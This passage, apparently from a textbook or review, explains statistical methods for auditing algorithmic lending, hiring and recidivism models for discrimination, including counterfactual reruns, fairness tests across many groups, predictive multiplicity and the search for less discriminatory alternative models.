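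A claimant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this idea to a Danish employer whose workers couldn't tell which criteria had affected their pay. Once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system was not discriminatory. By that logic, a lender with an inscrutable model would have to explain a gap between groups, whereas *Inclusive Communities* requires the plaintiff to identify the policy that caused it.

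## What can be learned by querying the deployed model?

The tests described so far start from records of past decisions. If a model made those decisions and someone kept a copy of it, an auditor can also run the model again. She can enter an applicant's file, change one entry and see whether the decision changes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, the result is a fact about the model and has no standard error. But she can change only the model's inputs, and she usually still needs statistics to make claims about whole groups of people.

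### Rerunning one decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A hiring manager may lie about why she rejected someone, or may not know. Nobody can erase her memory of an applicant and then show her the same one with only the sex changed. Experiments with invented résumés can measure discrimination only on average. In one the paper describes, résumés with typically white names received 50% more calls from employers than otherwise identical ones with typically African American names. This doesn't show that a particular employer rejected a particular résumé because of the name.

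An auditor who can run the model can test whether group membership changed the decision about one person. Suppose the invented lender had added 0.3 to the score of everyone in group B, which Regulation B forbids. An applicant from group B with debts worth 0.40 of income, one late payment and an income of $60,000 would score −1.2, a default probability of 0.23, and the lender would refuse the loan. With the group changed to A, the score is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18, so the lender would approve it. Running the model twice shows that the lender refused this applicant because of their group. The study in *McCleskey* covered more than 2,000 cases but could not show that race had affected one particular defendant's sentence.

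The auditor could read the 0.3 directly from a formula this short. Nobody can do that with thousands of boosted trees, but they are just as easy to run. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend examining a model's data and probing its outputs instead of reading its code.

Reruns also give exact counts. If the auditor reruns all of last year's applications with the group switched and 212 decisions change, that count has no margin of error. She needs statistics only if she reruns a sample. If she reruns 1,000 applications chosen at random from a much larger number and no decision changes, she can be 95% confident that the switch would change at most 0.3% of all the decisions.

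### The screener and the trainer

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the deployed model that scores each applicant, from the trainer, the training algorithm that builds the screener from past data. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which outcome to predict, which characteristics to offer it, and which past cases to learn from. Rerunning the screener can show that a characteristic affected a decision, but not whether those choices were fair.

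A police department could train a model to find recruits who will make many arrests or recruits who will get on well with the community, and the two models would favour different people. If an employer trains a model to predict whom its managers would have hired, the model will copy the managers' biases. The choice of past cases can also bias a model. Suppose a manager felt threatened by very competent women, so the only women he hired were those who interviewed badly. If interview performance predicts job performance but is missing from the data, a model trained on the people he hired will underrate women.

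An auditor can test these choices by retraining the model with a different outcome or list of characteristics and comparing the gaps between groups. This comparison does have sampling error if the claim is about the choice in general, because another sample of past workers would have produced different models.

She can also train her own model on the firm's data. If hers predicts the chosen outcome much better, the firm may have built its model carelessly, or someone may have hidden a penalty for women in the code. This check mainly catches large penalties, since a small one may barely affect accuracy.

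All of this depends on the firm having kept the model, the training data and the chosen outcome, and on the auditor getting access to them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require such records, and warn that without safeguards algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Systems that retrain constantly, such as search engines and online advertising, may not keep a copy of the model that made a given decision. Vendors often resist disclosure because the model is what they sell. If a lender has replaced its model since it refused an applicant, running the new one proves nothing about the refusal. A sensible first step is therefore to run the applicant's original file through the model and check that it returns the score the lender recorded at the time.

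### What changing one entry can miss

Most lenders' models don't take race or sex as an input, so an auditor can't change either one and see whether the output changes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a model without race as an input can still use a correlated characteristic in its place.

Switching the other inputs one at a time may not reveal this. In the earlier example, applicants in group A apply by phone at weekends and by computer on weekdays, and those in group B do the reverse. Suppose a tree-based model adds 0.10 to the default probability of everyone who follows group B's pattern. If the auditor switches the device for every applicant, half the scores rise by 0.10 and half fall by 0.10, so the average effect of the device is zero. She could tell from the individual changes that the device matters, but she would also need to know each applicant's group to see that device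 and day together identify group B.

Removing characteristics that track race may not close a gap either. When the researchers trained a random forest in the simulation of Boston mortgages, leaving out race barely changed the differences in predicted default risk between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Also leaving out the ten characteristics most closely correlated with race reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. The remaining gap could reflect real differences in debts and income rather than the forest reconstructing race, because the researchers had assumed that race had no direct effect on default.

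Rerunning a model on an altered file can also flag one that treats people better. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm whose managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model without the workers' sex as an input has to treat all ratings alike, so it underrates the women. A model with that input can learn to ignore the women's ratings. Switching the sex in a worker's file would change the second model's prediction but not the first's, even though the first passes on the managers' bias.

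The changed file may also not match any real applicant. Suppose the auditor wants to know how the lender would have treated the applicant above, before any adjustment for group, with an income of $90,000 instead of $60,000. If she changes only the income entry, the default probability falls from 0.18 to 0.14. But debt as a share of income is a separate entry, and leaving it at 0.40 means that the applicant now owes $36,000 instead of $24,000. If the debt stays at $24,000, the share falls to 0.27 and the probability to 0.10. Both probabilities are correct outputs of the model, but they are for applicants with different debts.

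With race or sex, it is even less clear which other entries should change. The usual test for disparate treatment changes the protected characteristic alone, so it ignores any effect the characteristic had on the rest of the file.

### Stress tests for lenders

A regulator can also run a model to examine it before it is used on any customer. The paper that presents the Boston simulation proposes a "discrimination stress test", named after the tests that check whether banks could survive a recession. The regulator would apply a lender's pricing model to a chosen list of real or hypothetical borrowers, then compare the prices that different groups would pay.

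Most US lenders outside the mortgage market do not collect data on race, but with this method the regulator only needs to know the race of the people on its own list. It can also give every lender the same list, so that differences in results come from the models and not from each lender's customers. The researchers recommend keeping the list secret so that lenders can't tune their models to it.

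The result depends heavily on who is on the list. In the Boston area, a single random forest's predictions differed considerably between racial groups in Suffolk County, which includes the more urban areas, but were similar across groups in the more rural areas.

In the savings example, the gap in refusals was 15 points because 75% of group A and only 25% of group B had savings. In a town where the shares are 60% and 50%, the same rule would produce a gap of 3 points. A list that matches a lender's own customers shows how the model affects them, while a national list makes it easier to compare lenders.

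A regulator would also have to decide which borrowers count as comparable and how large a gap to tolerate, and neither can be settled by running the model. The gap on a fixed list has no standard error, but it does have one when used to estimate the gap in the wider population that the list represents. Under the current federal rules, a gap found this way would probably matter most for mortgages.

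### The worst difference between similar people

An auditor who isn't sure which entry to change can search for the change that matters most. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) turns this search into a statistical test. The auditor needs a sample of people with known outcomes, the ability to submit cases to the model, and a similarity measure, a rule for how different two people are in ways that ought to matter. She calculates how much the model's error rate would rise if she replaced each person with a similar person for whom the model does worse, with a limit on the total difference between the original people and their replacements.

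They tested the method on a logistic regression that they had trained to predict reoffending from records of people assessed by COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. Two people counted as similar only if they differed in nothing but race or sex. The test statistic was therefore the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or sex were different. This share averaged 6% over 50 repetitions, with a typical 95% interval from 5% to 7%. The model failed the test because the share exceeded their chosen tolerance of 3.65%, the midpoint of several estimates of the proportion of US prisoners who are innocent.

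A method that reweights the training data to reduce gaps between groups raised the share to 15%, because the new model relied heavily on race. If two groups have different files, a model may have to treat identical files differently to give both groups similar results. A lasso version, with a penalty chosen to pass the test, had a share of 2%, and its accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for the original model.

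With this similarity measure, a model that doesn't take race or sex as an input always gets a perfect result, however many proxies it uses. The statistic also leaves out some of the people with the strongest complaints. If the model wrongly labels a Black man as a future reoffender but would have labelled him correctly if he were white, he adds nothing to the total, because the model's error on him cannot get any worse.

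The confidence interval also requires that there be only a limited number of possible profiles. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, extend the approach to continuous characteristics such as income. For each person, an algorithm changes the file in small steps in whichever direction most increases the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, with a penalty for moving away from the original file. The auditor divides the loss at the end by the loss at the start. If the average ratio across n people is S and its standard deviation is V, she rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair when

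S − 1.645 × V/√n > 1.25

The 1.25 is 1/0.8, the inverse of the four-fifths rule's cutoff. If the average ratio is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 2, the left side is 1.24 for 400 people and 1.32 for 1,600, so the test would reject only in the larger audit.

They applied the test to models that predict, without using race or sex, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To decide which people were similar, they fitted two regressions that predict race and sex from the other characteristics, and ignored differences along the directions those regressions found. The test can therefore detect when a model relies on proxies for race or sex.

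| Model | Test statistic | Audits that rejected fairness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Trained to equalise results between groups | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained to treat similar people alike | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 0.77 |

A learned similarity measure is open to dispute. If working hours help to predict sex, the measure can treat people who work different hours as similar, and an employer might object that hours matter for pay. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues took the direction that should have been irrelevant and rotated it by 5 or 10 degrees. The test then rejected some models that relied heavily on a legitimate characteristic.

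The test also needs the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, so it suits a firm's own staff better than outsiders. A model may pass only because the search stopped too early. A failure is more informative, because the stated false-alarm rate holds in large samples no matter how long the search runs.

### Many groups at once

Auditors more often compare error rates between groups. A model may be fair to women on average and to older people on average but still do badly for older women. Checking every combination of race, sex and age produces many comparisons and many small groups. An auditor who tests 58 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about three false alarms even if the model treats every group alike.

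Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer methods that need only the model's predictions and the outcomes for people outside its training data. One gives a lower limit on the gap between each group and a benchmark, such as the overall error rate, and all the limits hold at once with 95% probability in large samples. For all but the smallest groups, the limit is roughly

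gap in the sample − c × σ/√(number of people in the group)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error measure. For a single group, c would be 1.645. To find c for many groups, the auditor draws new samples from her own records, with replacement, and recomputes every group's gap each time. She records the largest deviation across the groups, measured roughly in standard errors, and sets c so that 95% of these largest deviations fall below it.

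For 58 unrelated groups, c would be about 3.1. If a group contains 100 people who did not reoffend and the model wrongly labelled 30% of them as high risk, the margin is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for an auditor who tested only that group. Overlapping groups, such as Black people and Black men, make c smaller because their gaps tend to rise and fall together. For very small groups, the margin grows faster than the formula suggests, to keep the estimates stable. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also notes that extremely small subgroups have their own uncertainty problems.

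An auditor can use the same method to check the coverage of conformal prediction sets in many groups, although no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee coverage at every exact profile. Cherian and Candès tested a 90% prediction interval on an artificial data set with one characteristic running from 0 to 5, checking coverage in 1,275 overlapping ranges of that characteristic. With 4,000 cases, they could say with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1.

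A less strict method flags groups for further investigation and limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. Cherian and Candès applied it to the COMPAS scores of 6,781 people in 58 groups, looking for false positive rates more than 5 points above average. A false positive is someone the score labelled high risk who did not reoffend within two years. They limited the expected share of wrong flags to 10%, so if repeated audits flagged 20 groups each, at most about two would be wrong on average. The groups they flagged included several African American subgroups.

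Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right error rate depends on the purpose of the audit. A regulator that wants to certify a violation should rarely accuse a firm whose gap is within the tolerance. Their test for this purpose has a 5% false-alarm rate in large samples when the gap equals the tolerance, and a rate close to zero when the gap is well below it. The test also gives a lower limit for the gap. If the tolerance is 5 points, a lower limit of 7 certifies a violation, while a lower limit of 2 shows only that a gap exists. For early screening, they offer more sensitive tests that accept more false alarms near the tolerance. Their proof that an auditor can control the share of flags that are wrong covers only groups that don't overlap.

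These audits need outcomes as well as predictions, which is a problem for lenders because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that fills in missing outcomes with calibrated predictions. Such predictions are much easier to trust if the cases with known outcomes were selected at random, but lenders do not approve loans at random.

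### Three million job applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of current staff. There were 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. The researchers count the rest as rejected, since an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to consider them.

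They counted a difference as adverse impact only if it breached the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant. When they pooled all the positions, they found no adverse impact on any racial group. When they tested each position separately, as US guidelines for employers require, they found it in many positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
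| Ratio to the rate for White applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had used the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling data across positions can hide a gap because large gaps at some positions are averaged with small or opposite gaps at others. If one position recommends 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, the pooled rates can be equal. But New York City's official guidance on its hiring-algorithm law appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers.

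The position percentages are corrected for the number of tests; without that correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. The correction doesn't cover the choice of comparison group, which is whichever group had the highest rate at that position, and in small samples the highest rate is partly luck. On the other hand, only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 who did, so they probably missed some positions with adverse impact. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the results don't show that any employer broke the law.

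People who applied several times also tended to get the same answer. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that relying on a single vendor causes the difference. But the experimenters designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, which would also lead to some people being rejected repeatedly.

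The researchers then asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, which would be impossible with human recruiters, and obtained results for 939 of them. None of the 939 was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52. If the 939 are a random sample, the researchers can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all applicants, or roughly 10,700 people, would be rejected by every model.

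Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated what would happen if people applied for additional positions, but only ones that shared applicants with the positions they had chosen. Applicants would need 25 applications to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Each model gives a fixed answer to a given set of game results, but the results themselves might change if the person played again. Pymetrics reuses them for 330 days, so one unusually poor session could affect every application in that period. Rerunning the models can't show how often a person's results would change, because that requires data from people who played twice.

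### Models that answer differently each time

An employer can also ask a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to judge a résumé. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same résumé can get a recommendation on one run and a rejection on the next. An auditor who runs it once under each of two names can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the name or from chance. If the model rejects the résumé 30% of the time whatever the name, the two runs will disagree 42% of the time.

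The auditor now has to estimate the probability that the model rejects a given résumé from repeated runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 30% and 40% at the 5% level, she needs about 360 runs under each name. She can measure this probability as precisely as she likes by repeating the same case, which she can't do for the default probability of a borrower who takes out one loan.

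To make a claim about applicants in general, she should spread the runs over many résumés. Suppose the effect of the name varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rejection rate is about 30%, and she can make 2,000 runs. With 10 résumés and 100 runs under each name, the standard error of the average effect is about 3.8 points. With 1,000 résumés and one run under each name, it is about 2.1 points, although she learns almost nothing about any single résumé. She should also use many names for each group, because a name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race. If she assigns the names at random, she knows the probability of each assignment and can use exact tests designed for random assignment.

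Suppose the model rejects a résumé 40% of the time under the applicant's name and 30% of the time under another name. By the arithmetic in Justice Brennan's dissent, the name made the difference in at least 10 of every 40 rejections, or 25%, but running the model more times can't show whether the applicant's actual rejection was one of them. An auditor could find out by replaying the original run with only the name changed, if the employer had saved the random numbers behind it and kept the same version of the model, the same instructions, and software that reproduces the model's answers exactly.

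## Would an equally accurate model have decided otherwise?

Many models usually fit the same loan records with nearly the same accuracy, and these models can disagree about particular people. Researchers call this multiplicity. Rerunning the lender's model on an applicant's file doesn't show how easily the lender could have ended up with a different one. An applicant can use multiplicity to argue that a refusal was a matter of luck, and a group can use it to argue that the lender could have had an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in refusal rates between groups.

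### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced two measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both start with a baseline model and a tolerance, such as one percentage point. Any model of the same type whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than the tolerance counts as a competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share who would get a different answer from any single competing model. Ambiguity therefore measures how many people could complain about the choice of model, and discrepancy measures how many decisions could change if the lender switched models.

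In one of their examples, 100 people differ in two yes-or-no characteristics, with 25 people for each combination. In loan terms, people with exactly one of the characteristics default and everyone else repays. A rule that adds up points and applies a cut-off must misclassify at least one of the four combinations. Four different rules misclassify only one, each a different one, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever rule the lender picks, at least one of the others disagrees with it about each person, so the ambiguity is 100%.

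Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. They can give different yes-or-no predictions for the same person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. With a one-point tolerance, that limit is 21% if the baseline is wrong 10% of the time and 67% if it is wrong 33% of the time. Multiplicity can therefore be greatest where outcomes are hard to predict.

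### Retraining the lender's model

An analyst can see how much a decision depends on the lender's particular data by refitting the model to resampled sets of loans, as in the cheap bootstrap, and comparing the predictions. This method addresses the same question as the reproduction intervals for averaged boosting, but works with any model the lender can retrain.

The applicant with an estimated risk of 0.18, whose score had a standard error of 0.25, would be refused the loan under about a third of the refitted models.

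The table below shows the risk that the deployed model and four refits predict for five other invented applicants. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.20 or more.

| Applicant | Deployed model | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Models that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 of 5 |
| Ben | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 2 of 5 |
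| Chloe | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 3 of 5 |
| Dev | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |
| Ella | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

If the refits are about as accurate as the deployed model, the ambiguity among these five people is 60%, because at least one refit reverses the decision for each of Ben, Chloe and Dev. The discrepancy is 40%, because refits 1 and 4 each reverse two decisions and no refit reverses more. Both figures would be lower across all applicants if most applicants were further from the cut-off than these five.

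Ella's decision never changes, but her estimated risk ranges from 0.36 to 0.47, which matters if the lender sets interest rates by risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to risk estimates by counting the people whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount.

### Evidence from recidivism scores

Most of the early evidence comes from predictions of reoffending. Marx and colleagues used eight US data sets on defendants and released prisoners, each covering 5,380 to 114,522 people. For each data set, they found the linear scoring rule with the fewest errors. Then, for each person, they searched for the most accurate rule that gave that person the opposite prediction, and counted the person as ambiguous if that rule's error rate was within one percentage point of the first rule's.

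Between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the data set, received conflicting predictions from similarly accurate models. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, the share was 44%, and switching from the baseline model to a single competing model could change 17% of predictions. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, 73% of African Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37% of white people.

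The rule behind the 17% figure had an error rate of 34.5% on held-out cases, against 33.4% for the baseline. With roughly 1,100 held-out people, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the data can't show which rule is better.

These figures describe the worst case over every possible linear rule. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 penalised logistic regressions with different penalties, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same data. Retraining finds only some of the competing models, so it can reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

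Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often models disagree, which says more about a typical retraining than the worst case does. They trained 101 models on resampled data and calculated each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree:

1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them predict each outcome. If 60 of 101 models approve a loan and 41 refuse it, the self-consistency is 0.51, about what coin tosses would give. A split of 82 to 19 gives 0.69. With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5.

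They also found that gaps in error rates between groups, which many papers report for these benchmark data sets, mostly became small when they averaged over many models. A researcher who trains only a few models may therefore blame a method for a gap that retraining would remove. But this doesn't excuse a lender whose deployed model has a large gap, because that is the model its applicants faced.

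### Findings from 2026

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of these people. If 78 models are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the level here, two of them could in theory agree on as few as 54% of people on average.

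The rules gave quite different weights to the same characteristics, but all 78 led to the same decision for nearly 70% of the people. Most of the others were close to the cut-off. This fits the earlier work better than it may seem to, because at least one rule gave a different decision for the other 30% or so, which is within the range that Marx and colleagues found. Average agreement can be high while ambiguity is also high, and ambiguity can only rise as researchers add models.

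Singh and Castillo also allowed only rules in which a worse record never lowers the score. They suggest that such requirements may have reduced the disagreement by excluding some of the competing models.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared logistic regression with neural networks on simulated data with five characteristics. They trained each model 100 times on different samples and tested it on 10,000 people. With 500 training cases, all the models were between 72% and 74% accurate. For people whose true risk was between 0.40 and 0.50, the central 95% of the predictions spanned 26 percentage points for an ordinary logistic regression and 49 points for a neural network with two hidden layers. With 5,000 cases, the spans fell to 8 and 15 points.

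The researchers then kept the 500 cases the same and changed only the random seed. The logistic regression gave the same answer every time, but the neural network's predictions still spanned 14 points. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of resampling the data, though in this setting it was less than a third as large.

Unstable predictions don't always lead to unstable decisions. The same researchers looked at deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, where 7% of patients died and the relevant cut-off was a risk of about 7%. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose predicted risks were so far above the cut-off that the variation rarely changed their classification.

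### When every model agrees

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Cooper and colleagues point out that a training procedure can produce models that all agree about a person and are all wrong. With enough loans, every refit of the additive model that ignored interactions would overrate applicants with high debts and clean payment records. If the file leaves out savings, retraining on it can't reveal that savings matter.

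Agreement between models does not make the outcome certain either, since some people with a correctly estimated low risk will still default. Two models that estimate an applicant's risk at 0.199 and 0.201 barely disagree about the risk, but if the cutoff lies between those estimates, one approves the loan and the other refuses it.

A low flip rate therefore doesn't rebut a claim that the lender overestimated an applicant's risk. A high flip rate shows that the lender's data and method don't determine the decision, but not that a refusal was a mistake.

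### Is a decision that flips arbitrary?

Cooper and colleagues regard a decision that depends on the training sample as effectively arbitrary, and propose that the system decline to make it. Their method predicts by majority vote among many models but abstains when a person's self-consistency is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, roughly 85% of the models must agree for the method to make a prediction. On a data set about income, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people on whom the method abstained, but only 8% of those for whom it made a prediction. A single model was wrong about 17% of everyone. So the method sets aside many of the cases that a model would get wrong.

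The drawback is that the method leaves many cases undecided. With random forests on the COMPAS data, it would abstain for almost half of the people. A lender that referred every ambiguous applicant to a loan officer would refer an even larger share, because one dissenting model would be enough to make a case ambiguous. It is also unclear whether the officer's decisions would be less arbitrary, because an officer can't be retrained a hundred times, as a model can, to see how much the decisions vary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether disagreement between models affects the decisions people make with the models' help.

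Another option is to give the person the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo assigned each prisoner the lowest score that any of their rules produced, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single scoring rule, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two error rates equally, stayed at about 70%.

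Part of this success may be specific to their data. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training cases but only 29% of the test cases, so the rules probably overestimated risk, and any policy that lowered the scores would have helped. A lender that copied the policy would approve Chloe and Dev as well as Ana and Ben. It would also approve more people if it trained more models, even though the number of models has no bearing on whether an applicant will repay.

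The main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that any fixed rule draws a line somewhere, and small differences matter for people close to it. An abstention threshold adds another line, because an applicant with a self-consistency of 0.74 goes to a loan officer and one with 0.76 does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that comparing individual predictions is not enough to validate a prediction method, and that people should judge decisions by the reasons behind them, as law and ethics often do. On this view, Chloe has no complaint if the lender had good reasons for its method and applied it to everyone.

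This reply is convincing when the method places people consistently and any reasonable analyst would put Chloe close to the line. It is much weaker when one person's risk estimate can fall anywhere in a 49-point range. Then the side of the line a person falls on depends mainly on the sample, and the lender can't honestly say that the decision followed from the file.

A random seed is no reason for a decision, and a lender can easily remove most of its influence. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that averaging over many models trained with different seeds makes any learner with bounded predictions stable across seeds. If an applicant's estimate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 100 models has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average still depends on which loans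 the lender happened to have, and reducing that dependence takes more data or a less flexible model.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. They propose that providers train several comparable models and tell the organisations using the system how much the models' predictions conflict for each person. The proposal rests on their reading of the Act's text, as they had no court rulings to rely on.

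### Less discriminatory alternatives

Equally accurate models can treat groups differently, as well as individuals. This matters for the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them.

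Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out how accurate a model must be before equalizing approval rates has to make it perform worse. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 900 would repay in group A and 800 in group B. A lender that foresaw every outcome would approve exactly those applicants, leaving a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. To close it, the lender could refuse 100 group A applicants who would repay, which is 5.9% of all the good borrowers. If performance is the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of bad borrowers approved, the lender would then score 0.94. Any model that scores below 0.94 therefore has an alternative that performs at least as well with no gap. Real credit models score far below that, so a lender can't claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable.

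The lender may not be able to find the alternative, since the argument assumes knowledge of who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, even for a lender that knows every file's true risk. Such a lender could still get as close as it likes to that rule with a reasonable amount of computation.

The simplest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to retrain the model many times and keep the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on three public data sets, using samples of 3,000 people. The gap often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than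 five.

They also give a rule for when to stop. After t models, the lender can be 95% confident that the probability of the next one having a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After 100 models, this is about 7%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.37 points on average. The lender can stop when the expected reduction is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and can show a court the calculation. In the experiments, the actual gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a point after about 60 models. Hays and colleagues caution that commercial data sets may have millions of records, which would probably make retrained models more alike and the gains smaller. The guarantee also covers only repeating the same training procedure, so a plaintiff could still propose different data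 or a different method.

### Proving that an alternative is better

A smaller gap between groups on the available data may be partly luck. Suppose a lender has 2,000 held-out applicants, half from each group, and an alternative model gives a different decision from the current one for 9% of them. The standard error of the change in the gap is then about 1.3 points, so an apparent reduction of 2 points could easily be chance.

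Searching through many models makes the problem worse. If the lender tries 60 alternatives and none of them truly changes the gap, the best will appear to reduce it by about 3 points if the estimation errors are independent, or by less if they are correlated. As with any selection from data, the remedy is to test the chosen model on new cases.

Laufer and colleagues chose among up to 100 retrained models using one set of people, then measured the result on another. On a data set about income, choosing among resampled random forests reduced the gap by about one point, and performance improved slightly. Choosing among decision trees reduced the gap by 4.5 points. On a much smaller German credit data set, which had little gap to begin with, they found no reliable reduction. Even with the income data, the forest they chose had the smallest gap on the new people only 37% of the time. They therefore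 warn against penalising a company for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, because a company searching in good faith will often reject such a model.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun take a more exact approach for linear models. Laufer and colleagues describe it as an optimisation program that uses a fixed data set to search for a linear rule with a smaller gap while limiting both kinds of error. The program can determine whether such a rule exists for those records, but the improvement may not carry over to future applicants.

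In court, there may be no fresh cases to test a model on, because both sides have already seen the data. Laufer and colleagues show that a plaintiff could then nearly always produce a rule that looks better than the lender's. If no two files are identical, a rule can memorise who repaid in the lender's development data and approve everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the development data and show no gap in approval rates among the later applicants, but it would be useless. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work, and that a court should ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate and significantly less discriminatory in future. A complicated neural network deserves more suspicion than another model of the same type as the lender's.

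People also disagree about which data to use. If two models looked the same during development, but the one the lender rejected has a smaller gap on later applications, it would be unfair to blame the lender, because it couldn't have known this when it chose. But those later applications are good evidence about which model it should use from now on.

Lenders also differ on what counts as "equally accurate". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some accept alternatives within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance, and others accept any within its confidence interval. Under the second standard, a lender with fewer test cases would have to treat more alternatives as equally good. For a model with an error rate of 15%, the interval is about 1.6 points either way with 2,000 test cases and 0.16 points with 200,000.

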